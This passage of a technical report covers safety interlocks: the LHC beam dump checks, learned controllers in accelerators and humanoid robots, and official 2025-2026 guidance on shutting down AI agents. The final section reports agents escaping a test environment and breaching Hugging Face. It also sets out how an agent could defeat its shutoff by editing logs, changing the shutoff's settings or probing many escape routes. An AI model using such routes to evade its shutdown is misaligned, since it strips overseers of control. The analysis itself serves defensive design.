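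After major changes to the dump system in 2013 and 2014, CERN repeated much of this work. The plan included six weeks of tests from the control room, three months at high voltage, and further tests with and without beam.

### The analysis after each dump

Two programs analyse every dump. The internal check compares the kicker waveforms with fairly loose limits and confirms that the duplicate signals arrived. The external check analyses the waveforms again with tighter limits.

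| | Internal check | External check |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted difference in kick strength | ±4.5% | ±1.0% |
| Permitted difference in delay and rise time | ±600 nanoseconds | ±50 nanoseconds |
| Reference values | Shared by all kickers of one type | Separate for each kicker and energy |

The external check also compares measured particle losses around the ring with limits that depend on the beam's energy and intensity, as Magnin, Baggiolini and colleagues explain in *External Post-Operational Checks for the LHC Beam Dumping System*. It confirms that both trigger units detected the dump request and responded within one turn.

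Before an injection, another program confirms that the most recent dump has been analysed and that the analysis found no errors. Because the engineer in charge can skip this step, a failed analysis also sets a latch in the software interlock system, which blocks injection until an authorised expert resets it. Who may reset it depends on the kind of fault, which ensures that the right specialist has heard about it. At Salem, by contrast, restarting the reactor had depended on somebody noticing a delay on a printout.

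The tighter limits soon caught a fault that the internal check missed. After maintenance on the kickers, the external check reported a fault, which engineers traced to two badly connected trigger cables. The kickers still fired because four cables served each pair of switches, but the rise time had shifted by roughly the 50 nanoseconds that the external check allowed. Uythoven and colleagues note that the rise time normally varies by more than 100 nanoseconds with beam energy, so the shift was visible only when pulses at the same energy were compared. Without the external check, the kickers might have kept running with less redundancy than their designers intended.

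Magnin and colleagues describe a fault in which the kickers fired one turn too early because somebody had entered a wrong setting for a test mode during a technical stop. Every kicker's waveform was perfect and no particles went astray, but a screen in front of the graphite block showed the beam landing much too high. The program that read this image was still under evaluation, and it was the only one to detect the error, because the others checked whether each part had worked rather than where the beam had gone.

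A strict check also produces false alarms, which tempt staff to loosen it. In 2009, the analysis reported about 50 faults in one day on a single kicker generator whose pulse length varied. Engineers temporarily doubled the permitted range. Uythoven's *Beam Dumping System and Abort Gap* reports that they found a loose contact in that generator during the Christmas stop, so the alarms had been real. Most later errors came from missing data rather than faults in the dump system. Uythoven admits that false alarms annoyed operators and experts, but insists on keeping the expert reset.

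An inspection in the same period found that 15 of 60 resistors in a fault-detection circuit had broken. Each generator had two of these resistors, so the protection still worked. But because some redundancy had been lost, Uythoven advised against running a dangerous beam above an energy of 5 TeV per proton until staff had replaced the broken resistors.

### What "as good as new" is worth

CERN's original study rated the dump system SIL 4, the highest safety level, on the assumption that it begins every fill as good as new. The study modelled a year as 400 ten-hour fills (CERN, 2013).

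Suppose that either of two trigger channels can dump the beam, and that each has a 10% chance of failing unnoticed during a year. If nobody checks them separately, the dumps look normal as long as one still works. The probability that both have failed by the end of the year is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If a check after every dump finds any failed channel and staff repair it, the system fails only if both channels fail during the same fill:

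400 × (0.1/400)² = 0.000025

That is one year in 40,000 instead of one in 100.

As at Salem, common-cause failures limit the benefit. Even if only one failure in 1,000 disabled both channels at once, losing both this way would be four times as likely as losing them to separate failures in the same fill. Checking after every dump would not make common-cause failures rarer, because the first sign of one would be the next dump failing.

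On 8 June 2012, CERN found a shared fault of this kind (Wollmann, 2012). The two trigger units sat in the same crate, and laboratory tests showed that one failure in the crate's 12-volt supply could disable both, making it impossible to dump the beam. Operators dumped the beam in the ring, and the LHC stayed off until engineers added a circuit to monitor the voltage and trigger a dump if the supply failed.

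No earlier dump could have revealed this weakness, because the supply had worked every time. Engineers had to look for it by identifying what the two units shared and testing what happened when that part failed. They later moved the units into separate crates and added a direct connection from the beam interlock system to the kickers, which fires them 250 microseconds after a request even if both trigger units fail. This may cause an asynchronous dump, but the absorbers can handle that, and no other system can stop the beam if it isn't dumped.

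The checks after a dump also leave out equipment that the dump does not use. In autumn 2012, CERN changed the magnet settings in the lines that deliver beam to the LHC but did not adjust the protective collimators there. The collimators gave reduced protection for about seven weeks before anybody noticed.

Engineers found eroded electrical contacts on several kicker generators, and a normal pulse does not repair this wear. The graphite blocks wear too. CERN removed the original pair in 2018, after ten years, and later dismantled them. *Decommissioning and post irradiation examination of the LHC beam dumps* (2025) reports cracked graphite plates and displaced retaining rings inside. A kicker waveform does not show cracks in the block. Logged trends can help with the electrical parts. Magnin and colleagues say these trends let engineers anticipate some hardware problems before a failure.

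### Predicted and observed reliability

The original study predicted that faults in the dump system would cause 24 ± 6 false dumps over three years. In *Reliability Analysis of the LHC Beam Dumping System*, Filippini, Carlier and colleagues counted 29 from 2010 to 2012. The yearly number fell from 14 to 10 and then 5, partly because CERN replaced some poor components.

False dumps from all the protection systems made up about 14% of the 585 dumps above injection energy in 2012, or roughly 80. They reduced the time available for physics, but an empty ring poses no danger, so CERN can use sensitive interlocks.

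The good match is for false dumps, and is weaker evidence of how often the system would fail to dump a beam. That never happened in those years, but 1,000 successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about 3 dumps in 1,000. CERN needs far higher reliability than that, so Filippini and colleagues also examined how much redundancy remained each time a part failed. In three of 139 failure events none remained, so one more fault could have prevented a safe dump.

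The later study found 29 kinds of failure, 19 of which the original study had predicted. The other 10 were the main reason the later study lowered the rating from SIL 4 to SIL 3. It also found that the diagnosis had not always restored the system to "as good as new". In 2010, for example, staff did not fully resolve a power supply fault, and it caused a second dump.

### AI controllers at CERN's smaller accelerators

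CERN has mostly used AI controllers in the chain of smaller accelerators that prepares beams for the LHC. *Accelerators on autopilot* (Kain, 2025) gives four examples.

| Accelerator | What the AI controller adjusted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LINAC4 (2019) | Steering magnets | Average deviation below 1 mm after about 300 attempts, or 30 minutes |
| LEIR (2024) | 21 settings for injecting ions | Beam intensity better than nominal within a few dozen attempts after a foil change |
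| SPS (2024) | A correction for ripple from the electrical grid | Over 15% more ions transmitted, and proton losses about 1% better |
| SPS | Magnet currents, corrected for the magnets' recent history | In use in the control room |

These controllers adjust the beam, and none of Kain's examples gives one authority over an interlock. The controller at LINAC4 sometimes made the beam's path worse while it was learning. With a full LHC beam, each such mistake could cause a dump, so developers would probably have to train the controller in simulation or with a weak beam. Kain writes that AI assistants based on language models need more research before they are robust.

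### Language-model agents at other laboratories

An agent based on language models has run an experiment on the accelerator at the Advanced Light Source, a ring in Berkeley, California, that produces X-rays. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. A user asked in ordinary English for a study of how the gaps in certain magnets affect the size of the beam. The agent looked up the past gap settings, wrote a program to move each magnet through 30 positions and back, ran it and plotted the results. Preparing the experiment took minutes instead of several hours.

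The agent could read data freely, but an operator had to approve any program that changed the machine's settings. The software behind the agent, called Osprey, can also restrict which settings it may change and by how much. These limits are useful, but they are part of the control software, and the paper does not test separate hardware interlocks. It measures the time saved and reports that the agent respected the usual operating limits, but gives no error rate. An operator who approves a program has to understand every movement in it, which is harder than judging a single command.

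Eight facilities are deploying Osprey, according to *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Poitevin (2026) writes in *ILLUMINE, Agents, and the Path to Closed-Loop Control at LCLS* that language-model assistants and automatic beam tuning are "starting to work together" at the LCLS, an X-ray laser in California.

The Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, another X-ray ring, has used agents mainly on its experimental stations. At one station, an agent can focus the X-rays, scan a sample and search the images for a feature. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises developers not to rely on the agent to respect physical limits. If the equipment does not enforce them, the agent's tools must, and operators must be able to override the agent immediately. The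 existing controllers and safety systems keep final authority.

Du and colleagues acknowledge gaps in software protection. One of their tool servers, a program that carries out an agent's commands, can block only the commands that pass through it, and it does not detect when somebody moves a motor by another route. The server also has no step for human approval, because its designers left that to the program that runs the agent. If that program omits the step, the agent moves hardware without review.

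### Automating the reset

CERN now also automates some of what happens after an interlock trips. In *Automation in Accelerator Beam Transfer*, Ellison, Velotti and Algelly describe three cases in the smaller accelerators. One system, which restarts a magnet in the PS after minor faults, completed 15 recoveries after it was introduced on 23 May 2026. It logs each recovery and alerts an expert, and in the first week the logs revealed a recurring fault. Engineers also took no more than a day to automate the re-arming of the SPS beam dump.

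In the third case, a neural network makes part of the decision. An injection magnet in the SPS sometimes sparks, which trips an interlock on the vacuum pressure. Staff have to condition the magnet by gradually applying high voltage before they use it again. Harmless pressure spikes trip the same interlock but need no conditioning. The neural network distinguishes sparks from harmless spikes, and was right in close to 100% of cases from 2023. CERN plans to feed its output directly into the automatic recovery.

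The vacuum interlock would still trip regardless of the network's output. But if the network misclassified a spark as a harmless spike, the magnet could return to service without the conditioning it needed. The network's accuracy on old records is also little evidence of how well it would classify a kind of fault that first appears as the magnet ages. A fixed check of the magnet before restart, like the one that follows every LHC dump, would guard against such errors without relying on the network's diagnosis.

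## Humanoid robots in 2026: an emergency stop that depends on the learned controller

Unlike an empty accelerator ring, a humanoid robot standing still needs power and computation to stay safe. It stays upright only because its controller, usually a learned program, constantly makes small corrections. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The stop therefore has to rely on the same controller that the interlock is meant to guard against.

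Four engineers at Siemens examined this problem on a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. Their paper, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), calls it the "fail-passive gap", because the usual safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless.

### Why cutting the power works for an arm but not for a walking robot

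A factory robot arm is bolted to the floor. When the safety system cuts its power, brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is. Engineers call this a Category 0 stop. Nothing else has to work after the stop, so it doesn't matter if the controller crashes.

Brakes on a humanoid's joints would not have the same effect. While the robot is walking, its centre of mass is often not above the foot it stands on, so with locked joints it would topple like a statue. As a rough model, treat it as a rigid pendulum balanced on one point, with its centre of mass at height l = 0.7 metres. If the centre of mass starts a small horizontal distance x₀ from the point of support, that distance grows as

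x(t) = x₀ cosh(t/√(l/g))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Here √(l/g) is about 0.27 seconds, so an offset of 2 centimetres becomes about 42 centimetres within a second. The balancing policy (the learned program that keeps the robot upright) has to keep correcting such offsets during the stop and for as long as the robot stands.

Stopping faster can also be less safe, because an abrupt halt can leave the robot in a position from which the balancing policy can't recover. If one foot is in the air when the stop command arrives, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still.

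Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to Category 1, in which the machine brakes under control and its power is then cut. But the humanoid's stop can't end with the power off, so it looks closer to Category 2, which leaves the power on. The standard for machines' electrical equipment does not accept a Category 2 stop as an emergency stop.

### The stopping chain in the Siemens cell

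The robot carried one-inch cubes between two stations along a conveyor, in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor blocked most of the perimeter, and a light curtain (a row of light beams that a person interrupts by walking through) covered the open side. Interrupting the beams or pressing an emergency button started the following sequence.

| Step | Equipment | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
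| Detect the person | Light curtain | 11 |
| Read the signal | Safety input module | 4 to 10 |
| Decide to stop | Safety controller | 15 to 40 |
| Send the command | Wireless link | 30 to 39, with a limit of 192 |
| Receive it | Software on the robot's own computer | 5 to 20 |
| Come to a balanced standstill | Balancing policy and joints | 300 to 1,000 |

The wireless link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks each message. If no valid message arrives within the time limit, for example because the link is broken, a watchdog timer stops the robot, just as a missing beam permit triggers a beam dump at the LHC. After any stop, a person has to clear the curtain and acknowledge the event before the robot can move again.

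Established methods cover the equipment up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller, but not the robot's response. The receiver runs on an ordinary Linux computer alongside the balancing policy, so one crash could leave the robot unable to receive the command or stay upright. Moving the receiver to a separate computer would help with crashes, but the receiver would still have to pass the command to the balancing policy. The interlock is not independent, because a fault in that policy can both make the robot dangerous and keep it from stopping safely.

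Ding and colleagues compare this chain with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on conventional machinery. Both have the same three parts, but the reference design ends in two contactors that cut the power.

| Part | Reference design, dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | Calculable from the installed devices |
| Decision | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Calculable from the installed devices |
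| Stopping the machine | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No established figure |
| Total | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | No established figure |

The contactors' rate corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 79,000 years of continuous operation. Either contactor can stop the machine, and the safety controller checks that both respond. Engineers calculate the rate from how many operations such contactors survive and what share of their failures is dangerous. Under another standard, IEC 62061, with an explicit 10% allowance for common-cause failures, the calculated rate for the same two contactors is 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times as high.

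No comparable data exist for a balancing policy, whose success depends on the floor, the robot's speed and the position of its feet. If the policy failed to bring the robot to a safe standstill once in 1,000 demands, with one demand every eight-hour shift, it would have 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour. That rate is about 17,000 times the total for the reference design and too high even for SIL 1. Better light curtains or safety controllers would make almost no difference to it.

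### What twelve successful stops can establish

Ding and colleagues interrupted communication by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired network behind it, or stopping the safety controller. They tried each method three times. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

If the robot fails on a share p of such demands, the chance of twelve successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². This falls to 5% when p is 0.22, so the trials show with 95% confidence only that the robot fails on fewer than about 22% of demands. SIL 3 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. With one demand per shift, showing that the robot meets this limit would take nearly four million successful stops in a row.

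In all four methods, the robot stopped receiving valid messages, so the trials tested several network faults but only one kind of command to the balancing policy. The robot's position in its stride when the stop begins probably matters more than the fault that triggers it. If a stop were dangerous during 10% of the stride, twelve stops at random moments would have a 28% chance of all missing that part.

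The experimental plan also included trials in which people crossed the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up a cube or put one down, and trials of emergency stops while it walked or handled a cube. It called for 20 to 30 trials of each, with a minimum of ten. The paper reports no results for these trials, although the cell exists to handle people crossing the curtain. Ding and colleagues leave spurious stops, repeated restarts, tolerance of lost messages, and the relation between speed and stopping distance to a later study.

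### How far people have to be from the robot

A light curtain has to be far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before a person gets there. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = KT + C

K is the person's approach speed, 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from when the person interrupts the beams to when the machine stops. C allows for how far a person can reach through the curtain before it reacts. If the curtain detects objects of at least d millimetres, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres. For d = 30, a common value, C is 0.13 metres.

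Adding the longest times in the stopping chain gives 1.12 seconds, which the paper rounds to 1.1. This sum uses 39 milliseconds for the wireless link, the longest measured delay. But the watchdog allows delays of up to 192 milliseconds without registering a fault, so the worst case is 1.27 seconds.

| Assumption | T | KT | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest measured wireless delay | 1.12 s | 1.79 m | 1.92 m |
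| Watchdog limit | 1.27 s | 2.04 m | 2.16 m |
| Watchdog limit, and a standstill takes 1.5 s instead of 1.0 s | 1.77 s | 2.84 m | 2.96 m |

Using the watchdog limit adds 24 centimetres. The longest communication-loss trial, at 1.3 seconds, slightly exceeded this worst case, so the distance may need to be greater still. Even 1.92 metres is more than the width of the workspace and almost two-thirds of its length. The curtain would have to stand well outside the workspace, or the robot would have to stay at the far end.

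The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 m/s, it would cover about 0.14 metres before it began to slow down, and another 0.25 metres if it slowed evenly over one second. The formula also assumes the robot stays where it stopped. If it falls towards the person, it can reach about 1.3 metres further. Allowing for both the walking and the fall raises the distance from 2.16 metres to almost 3.9 metres, which is too much for many factory floors.

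### When wear slows the stop

Every additional tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres to the separation distance. Worn joints or a weak battery could plausibly slow the stop, although Ding and colleagues did not measure either effect. If the owner positions the curtain for a robot that stops in one second, and wear later increases this to 1.2 seconds, a person walking in at the assumed speed would arrive 0.2 seconds before the robot was still.

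Only an end-to-end test that times the stop from the interruption of the beams to a stable standstill would detect this. If the stop has a margin of 0.1 seconds and slows by 0.2 seconds a year, the rule used for worn vehicle brakes allows six months between tests. A battery can weaken within one shift, so testers should measure the stop at the lowest charge at which the robot is allowed to work.

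Stopping times already range from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, so a slowdown of a tenth of a second could go unnoticed. To detect it, maintenance staff would have to compare stops at the same speed and the same point in the stride, as CERN compares kicker pulses at the same beam energy.

Wear can also make the robot fall, not just take longer to stop. A robot with a weakened leg motor may still walk normally but move its foot too slowly to catch itself in a hard stop. Past stopping times may predict such falls poorly. At Salem, the NRC required each trip device to have at least twice the force it needed, and robot makers could set a similar margin for the leg motors' torque.

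### Learned monitors of whether a stop will work

One proposed remedy is a second neural network that continuously predicts whether the robot could still stop safely. It estimates the recoverable set of the Simplex architecture, but from examples instead of a proof. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained such a monitor for a G1 in four steps:

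1. They recorded the robot's states while it worked.
2. They loaded these states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each and noted whether the robot fell or hit something.
3. They trained the monitor to predict this outcome from the state.
4. They collected more examples of the kinds of state on which it made the largest errors.

On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor flagged 94.1% of the states from which a stop would go wrong, but also falsely flagged 30.0% of those from which it would go well. Simulated stops, not real ones, determined which states counted as unsafe.

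In the simulated task, most of the unsafe cases involved the upper body hitting something while the legs stood still, so the monitor may have learned more about where the furniture is than about balance. When Sun and colleagues increased floor friction in a simulation, the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the feet gripped instead of sliding slightly and the robot tipped over its feet. A new floor covering could have this effect without any fault in the robot.

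Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2 requirements because one setting recognised over 99% of unsafe states in simulation, though it also rejected 38% of safe ones. The miss rate of 0.6% falls in the SIL 2 band for rare demands, but it covers only the network's errors on one set of test data, not failures of the sensors, the computer or the stop itself. It also does not replace the standard's measures against systematic faults. Three of the Siemens engineers also worked on this monitor, and their later paper is more cautious and states that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

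Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy and two estimators. One estimator predicts the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other predicts how close the robot will come to falling before it is at rest. The robot attempts to stop only if both estimates have been favourable for five consecutive readings (a tenth of a second). Otherwise its joints go into a damping mode, which resists movement while the robot sinks to the floor.

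In 16,161 simulated stops, 797 attempts to stay upright would have failed. The estimators approved only 31 of these, but they also rejected 1,491 attempts that would have succeeded. With the estimators, the robot would have ended up on the floor about 2,290 times, nearly always in damping mode, compared with 797 falls without them. The estimators therefore reduce total harm only if sinking in damping mode does less than about a third as much harm as a failed attempt to stay upright.

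The estimators did worse on unfamiliar movements taken from recordings of people, where they classified 18.5% of the stops that would fail as safe. The researchers also commanded stops on a real G1 at especially risky moments. The robot failed in 3 of 30 trials of the easiest movement and in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest. The researchers inferred the falls from the estimators' own output because they had not recorded the robot's position, so these trials are weak evidence that the estimators are accurate.

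These monitors may be more useful before a stop than during one. In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 m/s but became much less reliable between 2 and 3 m/s. A monitor could slow the robot before it reached a state from which it could not stop. A fixed speed limit gives some of the same benefit, and engineers can check it without analysing a neural network.

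### Supports, fences, computers and cameras

Ding and colleagues recommend treating faults in the balancing policy as fall hazards that require physical protection. In a cell as small as theirs, one option would be a safety line from an overhead rail, which would hold the robot up when contactors cut the power. The final element would again be something engineers can inspect and load-test, although a frayed line or worn hook could go unnoticed until the robot fell. The line would also restrict where the robot can go.

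The robot could also kneel or sit on a support, which needs no rail. Contactors could then cut the power, and this would be a true Category 1 stop. But the balancing policy still has to get the robot into that position, and if kneeling takes two seconds longer than stopping upright, the separation distance grows by 3.2 metres. Kneeling or sitting is therefore better suited to ending a stop than to protecting somebody who is already approaching.

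If a fence keeps people out of reach, the power can be cut while the robot is still moving, because a fall can damage the robot but cannot injure anyone. The gate should stay locked until the robot is at rest, so that nobody can reach it before it has stopped. Conventional locks and contactors can do all this. However, the fence prevents people from sharing the space with the robot, and sharing the space is often the reason for buying a humanoid.

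Several vendors are working on the onboard computer. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computer has a separate safety section, with its own power and clock, that is "SIL 3 capable". It also says that Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building the computer into its system for detecting people. Such hardware could replace the uncertified receiver in the Siemens cell. But "capable" means that a company can use the component in a SIL 3 system, and the company must still show that the whole system qualifies. Even on a reliable computer, a balancing policy can make a bad decision.

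NVIDIA also offers a design that uses AI and cameras around the workplace to detect people and adjust the robot's behaviour. If a camera detects someone 4 metres before they reach the light curtain, the robot gains 2.5 seconds to slow down or finish a step. That could make hard stops rarer and easier, so the cameras are a useful addition to the curtain. But they would be a poor replacement for it, because their perception is learned and the balancing policy would still have to carry out their commands.

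### Standards and law for AI-controlled machinery

No dedicated standard yet covers the emergency stop of a balancing industrial robot. The international body ISO is preparing one, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. By June 2026, the text had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national members comment on it. Another ISO draft, for other industrial mobile robots, excludes balancing robots.

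Work on the balancing-robot standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which sells robot components and takes part in the working group. Publication is therefore likely around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the text as a European standard too.

ISO and IEC are also writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification on AI and functional safety. Like ISO/IEC TR 5469, it covers non-AI safety functions that protect systems that use AI. According to DIN's project description, Part 1 will set requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

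Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, works on the specification. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) wrote that anyone defending the use of AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that people might one day have to explain why they had not used it. He wants AI developers to adopt ordinary safety management, such as control of requirements and versions and solid proof that the concept works.

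In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Machines already on the market under the old directive by 20 January 2027 may remain on sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of a package to simplify digital law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the French body EUROGIP, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* warns manufacturers not to mistake this for a delay, because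 the January 2027 date has not changed.

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning before they are sold. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* points out that software can be such a component. It is debatable whether the wording covers a network that stops learning before sale. The rule does not apply to contactors or conventional light curtains, because they contain no machine learning.

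A humanoid behind a fence can therefore have a conventional safety function that excludes the learned policy, but a free-standing one probably cannot. The AI Act now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A balancing policy that has to hold the robot upright during an emergency stop seems to fit both descriptions. If the ISO work keeps to its schedule, manufacturers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation for about a year and a half before there is a standard for how such a robot should stop.

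## Shutoffs for AI agents in plants and data centres: official guidance of 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, usually a language model, to carry out a task by operating other software. An agent in a data centre might read the sensors of a waterworks a hundred miles away, change its pump settings and order spare parts. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. Governments are writing guidance on shutoffs partly because of an incident in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

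### Conventional control as the fallback in a plant

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the earliest of three official texts on the subject. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as those at a dam or a sewage works.

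In voluntary guidance, the agencies ask owners and operators of critical infrastructure to make sure that every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds at which it does so. They also advise operators to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety procedures, and to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

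The safe state here is a waterworks running on its old automation, which resembles the backup controller in the Simplex architecture. Manual control is a less certain fallback. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. Manual control can therefore deteriorate even while all the equipment works. The agencies don't say how often operators should test it.

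### Britain's advice on halting agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its advice as a blog post on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice is mainly for organisations that build environments where agents work with significant autonomy.

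These organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately. The NCSC notes that, besides stopping the agent's own process, they may have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. It grades network restrictions on four levels, from an agent that can reach anything to one that has no external network and uses a model on local computers. At the most restricted level, the shutoff has far fewer connections to cut.

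The advice is not binding. The British government has since promised to consider stronger protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement placed no obligation on AI developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

An organisation can also avoid the problem by not using an agent. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian and US agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value.

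### California's order and the recommendations that followed

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 directing state officials to study a mandatory shutoff for the most advanced AI models. The order did not require companies to build one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports. Officials would also consider placing independent third parties inside AI companies to check their safety evaluations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly.

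The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use this power when a company refuses to act, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down. The demonstration matters because a company can have a shutoff that doesn't work, such as the disabled switch at the Buncefield depot.

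The panel also recommends that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire them. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues. None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

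### Sensor, logic and final element in software

A shutoff for an agent has the same three parts as an interlock on a tank: a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. The sensor is whatever reveals that something is wrong, such as a record of the agent's network connections. The final element cuts off something the agent needs, but some of its work may continue.

| What the final element cuts | What stops | What may continue |
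|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | That copy of the agent | Other copies, and programs it started elsewhere |
| The connection to the model | New decisions | Scripts that are already running |
| Network access | New commands to other systems | Work on the agent's own computer, and jobs that other systems have accepted |
| Credentials | New logins | Open sessions, if the other system checks only at login |
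| Power to one computer | Everything on that computer | Copies and jobs on other computers |

The logic may be a fixed rule, a person or another AI system. A fixed rule could cut the agent's network access whenever it tries to contact an address not on an approved list. A person can judge unusual cases but takes longer. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that somebody must be able to stop an agent without first holding a meeting.

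OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Axios reports that the company wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Such a monitor can detect dangers that no written rule covers, but it is a guard rather than an interlock because it is a learned system.

### What the agent and its shutoff often share

An agent and its shutoff can easily share parts, because both are software and often run in the same data centre:

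- If the agent works under an administrator's account, it may be able to change the shutoff's settings.
- If it can edit the logs that the sensor reads, an error or a deliberate change can hide what it did.
- If the shutoff command travels over the agent's network, congestion or an outage can block it.
- If the monitor uses the same model as the agent, both may misjudge the same situation.

The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs, and making logs unalterable where possible. It also advises separating the agent from its supporting systems and from the computers that run the model.

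The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in these controls. The usual formula, λτ/2, therefore understates the danger of a hidden fault when an agent keeps trying. Suppose there are 100 routes out of the agent's environment, and each has an independent 1% chance of having been left open by mistake. An agent that happens to try one route has a 1% chance of getting out, but the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, if it tries them all.

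### Commands that must arrive and permissions that expire

The waterworks agent needs a credential to change the pump settings. Staff can stop the agent by sending the pump system a command that revokes the credential. This is an energise-to-trip design, because the agent keeps its access if the command does not arrive.

The alternative is a credential that expires after a few minutes unless a separate service renews it. The service stops the agent by not renewing the credential. This is a de-energise-to-trip design, like the LHC's beam permit. The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime.

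If the revoking service breaks down, the agent carries on and nobody notices that the shutoff no longer works. With one such failure every ten years on average and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05. If the renewing service breaks down, the agent loses its access although there is no danger, which is a spurious trip.

How often this happens depends on how long each permission lasts. The following table assumes that the renewing service has ten 5-minute and two 1-hour outages a year, and that the agent resumes work as soon as the service returns.

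| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Longest time the agent can continue after renewal stops | Needless stops a year | Working time lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 12 | 2.7 hours |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 | 1.6 hours |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 0 | 0 |

Losing 2.7 hours a year hardly matters for an agent that orders spare parts. But whenever an agent that adjusts pumps is stopped, the conventional automation has to take over, perhaps when the agent has closed one valve and not yet opened another. The automation therefore has to handle half-finished changes, though each needless stop also tests whether it can.

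Designers can combine the two methods. Revocation normally stops the agent within seconds, and if the command gets lost, the permission still expires. The combination fails if one faulty service fails to act on the revocation command and keeps renewing the permission. A service that renews on a timer, without checking whether anything is wrong, can keep a faulty agent running, just as a relay with welded contacts keeps a circuit closed.

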